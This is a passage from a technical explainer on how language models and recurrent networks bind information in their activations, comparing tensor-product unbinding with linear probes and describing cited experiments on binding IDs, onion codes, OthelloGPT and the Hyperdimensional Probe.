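The tags also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruits, 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with tags from one about biographies. Random vectors gave 0.31, about chance. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, but they also found a question-answering task on which the model used a different mechanism.

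If a country's vector contains only the country and a tag, unbinding cannot recover *Alice* from it, whatever role is used. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that even the tag could be hard to find. The tags within a passage only need to differ from each other, so a model could in principle use effectively random tags for each passage, and a probe trained across passages would then find no consistent signal.

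### Tags that record order

In practice, the tags seem to be regular. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used lists of seven objects, each in its own labelled box, such as the coffee in Box Z, and asked what one box contained. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to the vectors for the box labels. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction tracked the order in which the boxes appeared.

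Moving the vector for Box Z along this direction changed the answer. In one example, the list was coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the correct answer was *coffee*. Moving the vector by one to six steps gave *stone*, *map*, *map*, *string*, *watch* and *meat*, repeating *map* and skipping *coat*. The model seems to treat a range of values as the same place in the order, so a step of fixed size sometimes repeats or skips an item.

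*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended this to passages with several relations per person. For example, *Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin* might follow a similar sentence about Sean. A linear regression could recover from the vector at *Berlin* that it went with the second person and the second relation. When plotted, many such vectors formed a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation. Disrupting the part of the vectors that the regression used reduced accuracy, while disrupting a random part had little or no effect.

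A researcher who probes the *Berlin* token can therefore learn that the city belongs to the second person in the passage, but has to look at another token to learn that this person is Jose.

### Several retrieval mechanisms at once

Order alone doesn't explain how models handle longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three ways of retrieving an item. They separated these by copying the vector at the last token of one prompt into another prompt:

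- **Receiving prompt:** *Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea*, with a question about what Tim loves.
- **Source prompt:** *Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea*, with a question about what Ann loves.

After the copy, each mechanism predicts a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | *jam* |
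| Lexical | The group containing *Ann* | *ale* |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word *pie* | *pie* |

The answer *pie* could also mean that the copied vector already contained the answer. To check, the researchers changed the source prompt so that its answer was *cod*, which didn't appear in the receiving prompt. Copying the vector from the original layer no longer produced the source prompt's answer, but copying it from the next layer did. The vector at the original layer evidently held a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself, and the receiving prompt had no *cod* for it to point to.

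When the list had 20 groups, position determined the answer near the start and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that combined a broad peak around the indicated position with sharp peaks for the other two mechanisms. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

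The lexical mechanism encodes structure that unbinding could find. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at *tea* can include the earlier word *Tim*, and a probe at *tea* might recover both words. But the vector at *Tim* is complete before *tea* appears, so no probe there can recover what Tim loves. The models used the lexical mechanism mainly when the requested word came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mainly when it came first.

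### Storing position by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that stores a whole sequence in one vector but can't be read out linearly. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks with gates that control how much of each input enters the hidden state, to repeat lists of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units, and every size reached at least 95% accuracy.

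In the smallest networks, all the gates closed gradually as the list went on, so later symbols entered the hidden state at a smaller scale. In a simplified version with a scale factor of 0.4, the list Q M Z becomes:

Q + 0.4M + 0.16Z

A symbol has the same direction in every position, and only its size shows where it belongs. If each symbol is less than half the size of the one before it, it outweighs all the later ones combined. For a sequence that starts with Q and then M, the network first outputs Q, the largest contribution. It then receives Q back as input and subtracts it, which leaves M as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer at a time.

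They tested three hypotheses by learning to edit the hidden state so that one symbol in the output changed. Under the first, each position has its own subspace, meaning a separate set of directions. Under the second, each pair of neighbouring symbols has one. Under the third, the edit subtracts the old symbol and adds the new one at the scale for that position. The table shows how often each edit worked, by number of units:

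| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position by size | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last row alone doesn't show that a network stores position by size, since these edits also work on large networks that have separate subspaces. The evidence for the onion code is that two other probes failed on small networks. On 64-unit networks, a linear probe scored 0.01 and a small nonlinear network scored 0.04, while a probe that repeatedly found the largest symbol and subtracted it scored 0.97.

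The code also depends on how the network will use the vector. When Csordás and colleagues stopped feeding each output symbol back into the network, 64-unit networks learned a different code, which a linear probe could read with 0.89 accuracy.

Unbinding fails on the onion code in a predictable way. The sum for Q M Z is a TPR whose roles are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. These are multiples of each other, so no unbinding vectors exist. Self-addressing unbinding, which uses the role itself, gives:

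- first role: Q + 0.4M + 0.16Z
- second role: 2.5Q + M + 0.4Z
- third role: 6.25Q + 2.5M + Z

If the symbols' vectors are orthogonal and equally long, clean-up returns Q every time, so the list appears to be Q Q Q. Matching pursuit, which subtracts the strongest match before continuing, would recover the right list.

Small and large networks differ partly in degree. Each entry of a GRU's hidden state can have its own scale for each position, so a role is a list of scales that multiplies the symbol's vector entry by entry. If all the entries fade together, the roles are nearly parallel. In the 1,024-unit network, different gates closed sharply at different times, which made the roles easy to separate.

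### Does a good TPR fit answer the objection?

Zhang and McCoy reply that TPRs can capture codes like this one. Their evidence is that linear probes couldn't fully read the lists stored by GRUs and LSTMs, another type of gated recurrent network, but vectors from a fitted TPR produced the correct output almost every time.

The reply is right about how the vector is built. An onion code is a sum of symbols, each scaled according to its position, and only the decoding has to be nonlinear. The edit that Csordás and colleagues used is also a form of constituent surgery.

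But the reply doesn't show that unbinding can read the code. For the GRU that reversed lists, the fitted vectors gave the entire correct output 99.96% of the time. Zhang and McCoy also used unbinding to construct a probe for each position from the same fit:

| Position in the input | Ordinary linear probe | Probe built by unbinding |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58.70% | 57.34% |
| Second | 85.84% | 76.68% |
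| Third | 91.52% | 84.70% |
| Fourth | 98.40% | 97.32% |
| Fifth | 100.00% | 99.96% |
| Sixth | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Both probes fail in the same cases. Unbinding is linear, even with the step that undoes W, so it can't recover anything that no linear readout can recover. Giving the fitted TPR linearly independent roles doesn't help, because W can still map them onto the same directions.

The pattern of errors resembles an onion code. A network that reverses a list outputs the sixth item first and the first item last, and the items it outputs last are the hardest to read. But other codes could produce the same pattern. All of these networks had 256 units and needed to distinguish only 120 combinations of symbol and position. Csordás and colleagues studied networks with 270 combinations. They found that only encoding position by size explained the networks with 48 and 64 units, while those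 with 256 units had subspaces for neighbouring pairs. A direct test would fit TPRs to the smallest networks and report the accuracy of both the fitted vectors and unbinding.

It isn't known whether large language models use onion codes. Csordás and colleagues note that such codes suit reading a list in order but not looking up an arbitrary item. They also think large models might be under similar pressure to compress, because these models represent so many features in a limited number of dimensions.

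### Days in a circle

Some concepts occupy several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts or two parts that never occur together. They searched for such features by grouping similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order. Intervention experiments showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

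Fillers arranged in a circle can still be unbound, because a filler can be any vector, but mistakes are more likely. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are about 51° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. By the earlier calculation for random codes, telling them apart takes about 2.7 times as many dimensions as telling orthogonal vectors apart. Finding the role that *Tuesday* fills is harder still, because unbinding in that direction requires linearly independent fillers, and seven vectors that differ only within a plane can't be independent.

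Clean-up could also discard information by rounding every result to the nearest day. Engels and colleagues found that phrases about the time of day shifted a weekday's vector towards the previous or next day, which suggested that points between days might represent times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as *very rainy*, caused similar shifts.

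Moving a vector around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, weekday vectors also clustered around the seven days rather than filling the gaps. Rounding to the nearest day therefore loses little here, but it would lose more if a network stored a quantity that varied continuously.

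### What an unbinding probe would return

The output of an unbinding probe doesn't show which encoding a network uses, so the researcher needs other tests to tell these cases apart:

| Encoding | Result of unbinding | Type of result | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix or tensor binding with separable roles | The right filler | Success | Edit the pair and check the output |
| Relation in the distance between two tokens | No sign of the relation in either vector | False negative | Compare the two vectors |
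| Matching tags on two tokens | One item and its index | Partial readout | Swap the tags |
| Earlier word copied to a later token | Both words, but only at the later token | Partial readout | Probe every token in the group |
| Position by size | The first item for every role | Misleading success on the first item | Subtract the first answer and decode again |
| Points on a circle | The nearest known item | Success, or a partial readout if values in between matter | Measure the distance to that item |

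A TPR can also fit misleadingly well when a model uses binding IDs. A researcher might fit one to the vectors at the country tokens, using "first country" and "second country" as roles. The sum of a country vector and a tag vector is a linearly transformed TPR, because appending a 1 to each vector makes their outer product include every entry of both original vectors, and W can add these together. The fit can therefore be perfect, and editing the country will change the model's answer as predicted.

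The experiment that swapped only the names' tags left the countries' vectors unchanged, yet the model then gave Alice's country as Bob's. So the vector at *France* does not store the fact that Alice lives there, though a researcher whose passages always put Alice first could easily conclude that it does.

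## How does unbinding differ from an ordinary linear probe?

Most researchers who want to read a property from an activation vector train a linear probe instead of unbinding. A probe needs labelled examples but no hypothesis about roles or binding. To find the subject of a sentence, for example, it computes a score, or logit, for every candidate word:

logits = W_probe h + b_probe

Here h is the activation vector, and each row of the matrix W_probe is the direction the probe uses for one word. The probe's answer is the word with the highest score. Training adjusts W_probe and b_probe so that the scores fit the labels as well as possible. A probe for the object has its own matrix, trained from scratch.

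Linear unbinding gives a probe of the same form as an ordinary linear probe, but its W_probe comes from a model of how the network builds its vectors. The probes for different roles therefore share parts.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe can score well because it has learned the task, even if the network has not computed the answer. For example, if a vector identifies the word, a probe that labels parts of speech can memorise that *dog* is usually a noun, whether or not the network represents nouns as a category. Belinkov (2021) reviews this and other shortcomings of probes in *Probing Classifiers*.

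Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary has a random part-of-speech tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. *Dog* might always count as an adverb. The network can't have computed these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

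| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task but could memorise nearly all the random tags. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so probes there may rely more on memorising them.

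*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because they give a word such as *love* a single tag even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how briefly the labels can be described given the vectors. Control tasks are still used, often in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all the hidden states at one position the same random label, which shows how well a probe could do by recognising the position alone.

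A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much a property matters to the network. In every pretrained model that *Refit the Probe* (2026) examined, the layer where a probe was most accurate was not the layer where deleting the probe's direction harmed the model most. In a speech model studied in *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores don't show which property shapes the vectors more. The paper therefore uses an encoding model, which rebuilds the vectors from a set of known features, and measures how much the error grows when one feature at a time is left out. A TPR fit is also an encoding model, with filler-role pairs as its features.

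### Building a probe from a TPR fit

Suppose a researcher has fitted a linearly transformed TPR to a network, so that h ≈ W vec(S) + b. Here S is the matrix of bound pairs, and vec(S) lists its entries column by column. Zhang and McCoy turn such a fit into a probe for role j in three steps:

1. **Invert the output map.** Subtracting b from h and multiplying by W⁺, an approximate inverse of W, gives an estimate of S.
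2. **Unbind the role.** Multiplying this estimate by the unbinding vector uⱼ gives an estimate of the filler.
3. **Compare with the fillers.** The inner product of the result with each known filler vector gives one score per filler.

Every step is linear, so the three combine into one matrix and one offset:

W_probe = F (uⱼᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺ and b_probe = −W_probe b

The rows of F are the known filler vectors, I is the identity matrix, and the middle term does the unbinding.

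The earlier example with *cats* as subject and *dogs* as object shows what the rows look like. If W changes nothing and b is zero, the activation vector is h = [2.2, 0.32, 1.6, −0.24]. The subject's unbinding vector is [1, −0.75], which gives these rows and scores:

- *cats*: [1, 0.5, −0.75, −0.375], which scores 1.25
- *dogs*: [2, −0.3, −1.5, 0.225], which scores 1.85

*Dogs* scores higher although the subject is *cats*, because *dogs* has the longer filler vector. Dividing each filler vector by its length corrects this, and the scores become 1.12 for *cats* and 0.91 for *dogs*. The probe remains linear because the lengths are fixed. A probe for the object uses the same two filler vectors with a different unbinding vector, [0, 1.25].

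Inverting W is the hard part of unbinding. In the fits to recurrent networks, W compressed 4,096 numbers into 256, or into 512 for LSTMs, so it had no exact inverse. An approximate inverse can still work because lists of six items from 20 symbols vary along at most 6 × 19 = 114 dimensions, which is fewer than 256.

A plain approximate inverse also amplifies noise in any direction that W shrinks almost to nothing. In one test, Zhang and McCoy gave the TPR and the activation vector 400 numbers each. The inverse recovered the TPR from the fitted vectors but not from the network's own vectors, although the two were closely correlated. They therefore used a regularised inverse:

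W⁺ = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹ Wᵀ

A larger λ limits the amplification. Its value was chosen by testing how well the inverse recovered S from 128 real vectors with known contents. A constructed probe therefore needs labelled data too, to fit the TPR and to set λ.

### Constructed and trained probes

Zhang and McCoy compared the two kinds of probe on the recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists, and on sentences such as *the linguist will see the student*. For the sentences, they used three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and the period vectors of three language models. For the embedding models, the fits had an R² of 0.94 (ModernBERT), 0.92 (EmbeddingGemma) and 0.90 (Qwen3-Embedding-8B). For the language models, R² was 0.74 (GPT-OSS-20B), 0.71 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.64 (OLMo-2-13B).

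The constructed probes were usually almost as accurate as the trained ones. The table gives some of the results for sentences, with the trained probe's accuracy first:

| Model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3% / 89.6% | 100% / 98.0% | 96.5% / 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8% / 100% | 100% / 99.8% | 99.9% / 99.8% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 99.9% / 99.7% | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 98.3% |

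ModernBERT had the highest R² and the worst constructed probes, so R² is a poor guide to how well unbinding will work. Over 36 probes of the recurrent networks, the trained versions averaged 93.8% and the constructed versions 91.5%. The constructed version did worse in 26 cases and better in four. Its largest advantage, ten points on an LSTM, may come from a difference in input, since the TPR fit also covered the LSTM's cell state, a second vector the network carries along.

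Training a linear probe involves searching over all linear probes, including the one that unbinding would construct. With enough labelled examples, a well-trained probe should therefore be at least as accurate as the one from unbinding.

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the constructed probes work because the networks use the same filler representations in different roles. The accuracies alone don't establish this, because the fits had enough filler and role dimensions to act as lookup tables, with a separate vector for each filler-role pair. The probes could then be built from shared filler vectors even if the networks didn't reuse filler representations across roles. The fits to the embedding models provide better evidence. When some noun-role pairs were left out of the fitting data, R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on sentences containing those pairs.

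### Analogies and patches from the same fit

Constituent surgery uses a TPR fit to calculate how a vector should change when its contents change. Replacing one filler with another in role r adds:

W((f_new − f_old) ⊗ r)

This difference doesn't depend on the rest of the structure, which explains additive analogies such as *king* − *queen* ≈ *man* − *woman*. It also explains why the vectors of three lists could predict a fourth in the small recurrent networks. For example:

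[2 1 7] − [3 1 0] + [3 5 0] ≈ [2 5 7]

The subtracted list has 1 in second place and the added list has 5, but they are otherwise identical, so the difference between their vectors represents the change from 1 to 5. Zhang and McCoy replaced these two vectors with the difference calculated from the fit. This method was at least as accurate as ordinary analogies and needed one run of the network instead of three. In ModernBERT, the real differences for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to each other and 0.94 to the calculated difference. The fit uses thousands of sentences, which probably averages out some of the noise in any single pair.

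Zhang and McCoy then tested whether language models respond to these differences. They used activation patching, which means copying a vector from one run of a model into another and checking how the output changes. One prompt was *the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the*, which the model should complete with *linguist*. The other prompt had *actor* instead. They patched one vector at a time, at every layer and 14 token positions, and scored how far each patch moved the model towards the other prompt's answer. They then repeated the test with vectors constructed from the fit, using the calculated difference between *linguist* and *actor* as subjects to turn one prompt's vector into the other's.

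The two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.999 in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation is high partly because patching has little effect except at the subject in early layers and at the last token in later ones. The average gap between the scores is more informative. It was at most 0.0014, which suggests that the calculated difference contains nearly everything the models use to identify the subject in these prompts. But a lookup table would pass the same test, so the result supports additive contributions but doesn't show that they follow a general binding rule.

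### A shared factorisation of the Othello board

OthelloGPT, the network that learned to predict Othello moves, was never given a board, yet linear probes can read the whole board from its 512-number activation vectors. An ordinary set of probes uses one direction for each of three labels (empty, current player or opponent) on each of 64 squares, or 192 directions in total. The set doesn't specify any relation between the directions for "opponent on D3" and "opponent on D4".

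Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to make such connections. It treats squares as roles and labels, which they call colours, as fillers. The probe learns three things together:

- a vector r for each square
- a vector f for each colour
- a linear map M that turns the activation vector h into a matrix B, which represents the whole board

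The score for colour c on square s is rₛᵀ B f_c. Unlike the fits of Zhang and McCoy, this probe is trained only to predict the labels, not to reconstruct h.

The TPR probe used 52 numbers per square and two per colour. It matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with their 98,304.

Multiplying M by a square vector and a colour vector gives an ordinary linear direction for that combination. After removing parts that don't affect the answers, Lee and colleagues compared these directions with those of independently trained linear probes. The two sets of directions were almost identical when the square vectors had 64 dimensions and still very similar with 56.

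The researchers also used the TPR probe to edit the board. To change the colour of a square, they replaced its filler in B, mapped the change back to the activation vector with an approximate inverse of M, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The number of errors was close to zero, even when they changed several squares. Edits with ordinary linear probes worked about as well, so this test doesn't favour the shared version. Both results are probably best cases, because the researchers tried many edit strengths on each test position.

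### What the parameter saving shows

Most of the saving has nothing to do with shared structure. The probe turns the three scores for a square into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between them. Adding 5 to all three scores changes nothing. Two directions per square can therefore do everything that three can, and two colour dimensions are already the full number. An ordinary linear probe could make the same saving:

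| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Three directions per square | 98,304 |
| Two directions per square | 65,536 |
| TPR with 64 square dimensions | 69,638 |
| TPR with 8 row and 8 column dimensions | 65,670 |
| TPR with 52 square dimensions | 56,582 |

Compared with two directions per square, the 52-dimensional probe saves only 14%.

With 64 square dimensions, the probe does no compression. Each square's vector can have a single 1 in its own position, which picks out that square's row of B. The probe can then learn any set of linear probes, and Lee and colleagues accept that it merely rewrites them. This is why its directions match those of the linear probes so closely.

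The same applies to their trilinear probe, which gives each row and column of the board its own vector. Its eight row dimensions and eight column dimensions provide 8 × 8 = 64 slots, enough for every square to have its own, so describing 64 squares with only 16 vectors doesn't show that the probe contains much more structure. Lee and colleagues found that the learned row vectors were nearly orthogonal, as one would expect if the probe used them as labels for these slots. Only a version with fewer row or column dimensions would test whether the rows and columns share anything.

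The case for shared structure therefore rests on the compressed probe and the arrangement of its square vectors. To test whether compression alone explained the probe's accuracy, Lee and colleagues used singular value decomposition to approximate the 192 linear directions with a smaller set of shared directions. With about as many parameters as the TPR probe, the approximation was only 85% accurate, and it needed 50% more parameters to reach 99%. However, the linear probes were compressed after training and not retrained, while the TPR probe was trained within its limits. At equal parameter counts, the approximation also had only 80 independent directions, while the TPR probe could have up to 104. Training a low-rank linear probe from the start would be a fairer test.

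Two of their control experiments suggest that high accuracy doesn't require shared parts. In one, they replaced OthelloGPT's vectors with sums of random vectors, one for each square-colour pair. In the other, they trained the probe on boards whose squares had random colours. TPR probes reached 99% accuracy in both cases. A crosstalk calculation gives a similar figure. If the colours were independent and equally common, compressing 64 squares evenly into 52 dimensions would leave the right colour's score about 2.5 standard deviations above each wrong one, so it would be the highest about 99% of the time.

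The arrangement of the square vectors is stronger evidence. For each square, the researchers found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. They also predicted the similarity between two squares from how many rows and columns apart they were:

| Training data for the TPR probe | R² of the prediction |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's vectors, real games | 0.54 |
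| Sums of random vectors, real games | 0.24 |
| Boards with random colours | 0.03 |

Real games alone account for some of the pattern, since nearby squares tend to have related colours, but OthelloGPT's own vectors make it much stronger. M can compensate for many changes to the square vectors, so different arrangements can give identical scores, and training partly determines which one appears. The result concerns relations between squares and doesn't show that a colour contributes by the same rule on every square. A more direct test of this would leave some square-colour pairs out of training and check whether the probe could still read them.

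Lee and colleagues claim only that the linear directions have a shared factorisation, not that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate internal parts for squares and colours.

### Edits and new combinations

The best direction for reading a property is often not the best one for changing it, and Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace one cause to the way researchers fit probes. They studied linear regression probes, whose weight on each uncorrelated direction of variation in the vectors is:

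weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a tiny covariance can give a huge weight to a direction that hardly varies, even if the network doesn't use that direction.

To test this, they trained probes on Llama-2-7B to read the birth years of well-known people. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth followed. They also trained a direction specifically to succeed at these edits:

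| Direction | Reading error | Error after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on edits | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The error without any edit was also 13.7, so editing with the probe that read best had no effect. The probe without a penalty read poorly on new people, so testing it on them would have exposed the problem. But in a small transformer, the probe without a penalty read even new examples better than the probe with one, and edits made with it still had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty that makes edits work best.

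The same advice applies to the inverse in an unbinding probe. Zhang and McCoy chose λ by how well it recovered the TPR, which doesn't guarantee that the probe reads directions the network uses. Their edits avoid this problem because they use W, which describes how a filler enters the vector, rather than its inverse. A TPR fit therefore gives researchers an edit for every change of filler or role, while with an ordinary probe they have to find one themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a successful edit is evidence of causal influence but may affect several features at once, so it doesn't explain the mechanism.

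A binding model also makes predictions about combinations that a probe has never seen. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a person in a sentence was the agent, who acts, or the patient, who is acted on. At the last token, the probes were about 98% accurate in three language models when trained and tested on the same noun pairs. When the researchers trained them on pairs such as *doctor* and *nurse* and tested them on *driver* and *passenger*, accuracy fell to 28%, below the 50% expected by chance.

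A TPR would explain why the probes didn't transfer. Exchanging the roles of *doctor* and *nurse* changes the vector by:

W((*doctor* − *nurse*) ⊗ (agent − patient))

This direction depends on the nouns as well as the roles, so one learned from *doctor* and *nurse* need not work for *driver* and *passenger*. The formula predicts accuracy near 50%, so it does not explain the fall below chance, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the set-up of the test. At the person's own token, the probes transferred with 59–64% accuracy, slightly better than chance.

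If a network binds by a general rule, a TPR fit can calculate the direction for *driver* and *passenger* from their filler vectors and the two roles, without any examples of *driver* as agent. An ordinary linear probe cannot do this, because it learns a direction only from the examples it has.

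## What does translating activations into a symbolic vector code reveal?

The probes that Zhang and McCoy built by unbinding rely on a model of how a network's own vectors combine fillers and roles. Without such a model, a researcher can instead design a VSA code, train a second network to translate activation vectors into it, and unbind the translation. Unbinding works here because the researcher chose the binding rule. What the readout shows about the original network depends on how much the second network has learned for itself.

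### The Hyperdimensional Probe

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Lepri and colleagues (2025) tried this translation on analogies such as *Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to*, which a language model should complete with *peso*. They built 114,099 analogies from two standard collections of word pairs and simple arithmetic. The pairs cover 52 relations, including countries and their currencies, verbs and their past tenses, and numbers and their doubles. The first word of each pair is the key and the second is the value.

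The probe processes each analogy in five steps:

1. **Collect.** The language model reads the analogy without its last word. The probe takes the activation vectors at the final token from the upper half of the layers. In OLMo-2-32B, these are 33 vectors of 5,120 numbers each.
2. **Compress.** A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups of similar vectors, and the probe adds up the five group averages. This leaves one vector of 5,120 numbers.
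3. **Translate.** A three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters, the encoder, turns this vector into a code with 4,096 entries between −1 and +1.
4. **Unbind.** The probe multiplies the code, entry by entry, by the vector for a candidate word, such as *Mexico*.
5. **Clean up.** It compares the result with a codebook of 2,996 words and accepts a match if the cosine similarity is above 0.1.

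The codebook vectors are random lists of +1s and −1s, as in MAP. During training, the encoder learns to produce this code for the example:

sign(*Denmark* × *krone* + *Mexico* × *peso*)

Training used a short form of each analogy, *Denmark : krone = Mexico :*. The main experiments used the longer form with *is to*, so their vectors came from the final token *to* instead of a colon.

Compression makes the encoder much smaller. For OLMo-2, the encoder needs 71 million parameters instead of 742 million. Bronzini and colleagues expect compression to lose little information, because the vectors of neighbouring layers have a correlation of about 0.9. Compression also removes the need to choose a layer, but a successful readout then doesn't show which layer held the information.

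### How accurate is the translation?

On new sentences in the short form, the encoder got about 93% of the code's entries right, averaged over six language models, and its output had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the correct code. When Bronzini and colleagues shuffled the activation vectors, these scores fell to 75% and 0.50, a surprisingly high baseline for a code made of random vectors.

Rounding can explain why the shuffled baseline reaches 75% accuracy and a cosine similarity of 0.50. For about half of the entries, one pair contributes +1 and the other −1, so the sum is zero and has no sign. If the software rounds these ties to −1, three quarters of the code's entries are −1, and an encoder that always output −1 would get these same scores. The outputs in the shuffled test were nearly constant and close to −1. The 93% accuracy should therefore be judged against a baseline of 75%, not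 50%.

The rest of the calculation leaves a wide margin for error. A perfect code agrees with *Mexico* × *peso* in three quarters of its entries, so unbinding with *Mexico* gives *peso* a cosine similarity of 0.5. Flipping a random 7% of the entries lowers this to 0.43. An unrelated word scores about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the threshold of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance. With only two pairs stored in 4,096 entries, crosstalk causes almost no failures, so almost all of them must come from the encoder or the activations.

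### Reading through the output vocabulary

Bronzini and colleagues compared their probe with a simpler way of reading activation vectors. A language model's last step is to multiply its final vector h by an unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary:

scores = U h

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. It shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

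The logit lens has the same form as a linear probe, but its weights come from the model, so it needs no labelled examples. Two later methods are more flexible. The tuned lens applies a learned linear map and offset before the unembedding matrix. Patchscopes copies the vector into another run of the model and uses the output to interpret it.

These methods describe a vector in terms of tokens the model might output. A concept that takes several tokens has no row of its own in U, so Bronzini and colleagues had to accept partial matches, such as *pes* for *peso*. The scores also don't show how concepts are related, so high scores for *Mexico*, *Denmark*, *peso* and *krone* would leave it unclear which currency belongs to which country.

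The table gives the share of analogies for which each method found the right word. The logit lens could use any layer in the upper half of the model.

| Model | Model's top prediction | Logit lens | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 27% | 30% | 69% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 37% | 41% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35% | 47% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 59% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 53% | 71% | 88% |
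| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 77% | 87% |
| Average | 35% | 54% | 83% |

Llama 4 is better at analogies than its 8% accuracy suggests. Its top prediction was a space 76% of the time, but its top five predictions included the right word for half of the analogies. The probe also outperformed the top five predictions, which contained the right word 62% of the time on average.

For the analogy *king is to queen as son is to*, OLMo-2's most likely next tokens were a question mark and *father*, while *daughter* ranked 37th. The logit lens found none of the relevant words, but the probe returned *son* and *daughter*. Bronzini and colleagues interpret such cases as information that the model holds but doesn't output. The encoder may instead have learned during training that *son* goes with *daughter*. The logit lens couldn't have learned this because it wasn't trained on the word pairs.

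### Blank results on arithmetic

For 12% of the analogies, the probe found no word above the threshold. Bronzini and colleagues broke these failures down by type for two models:

| Type of analogy | Llama 4 Scout | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Category membership, such as *limousine* and *car* | 38.8% | 30.8% |
| Semantic relations, such as *Croatia* and *Croatian* | 10.0% | 3.9% |
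| Facts | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Verb forms and grammar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Prefixes and suffixes | 1.1% | 0.8% |

They suggest that arithmetic and category membership require more abstract reasoning, and that analogies between numbers are rare in the models' training data. On this view, the models' own representations are blank.

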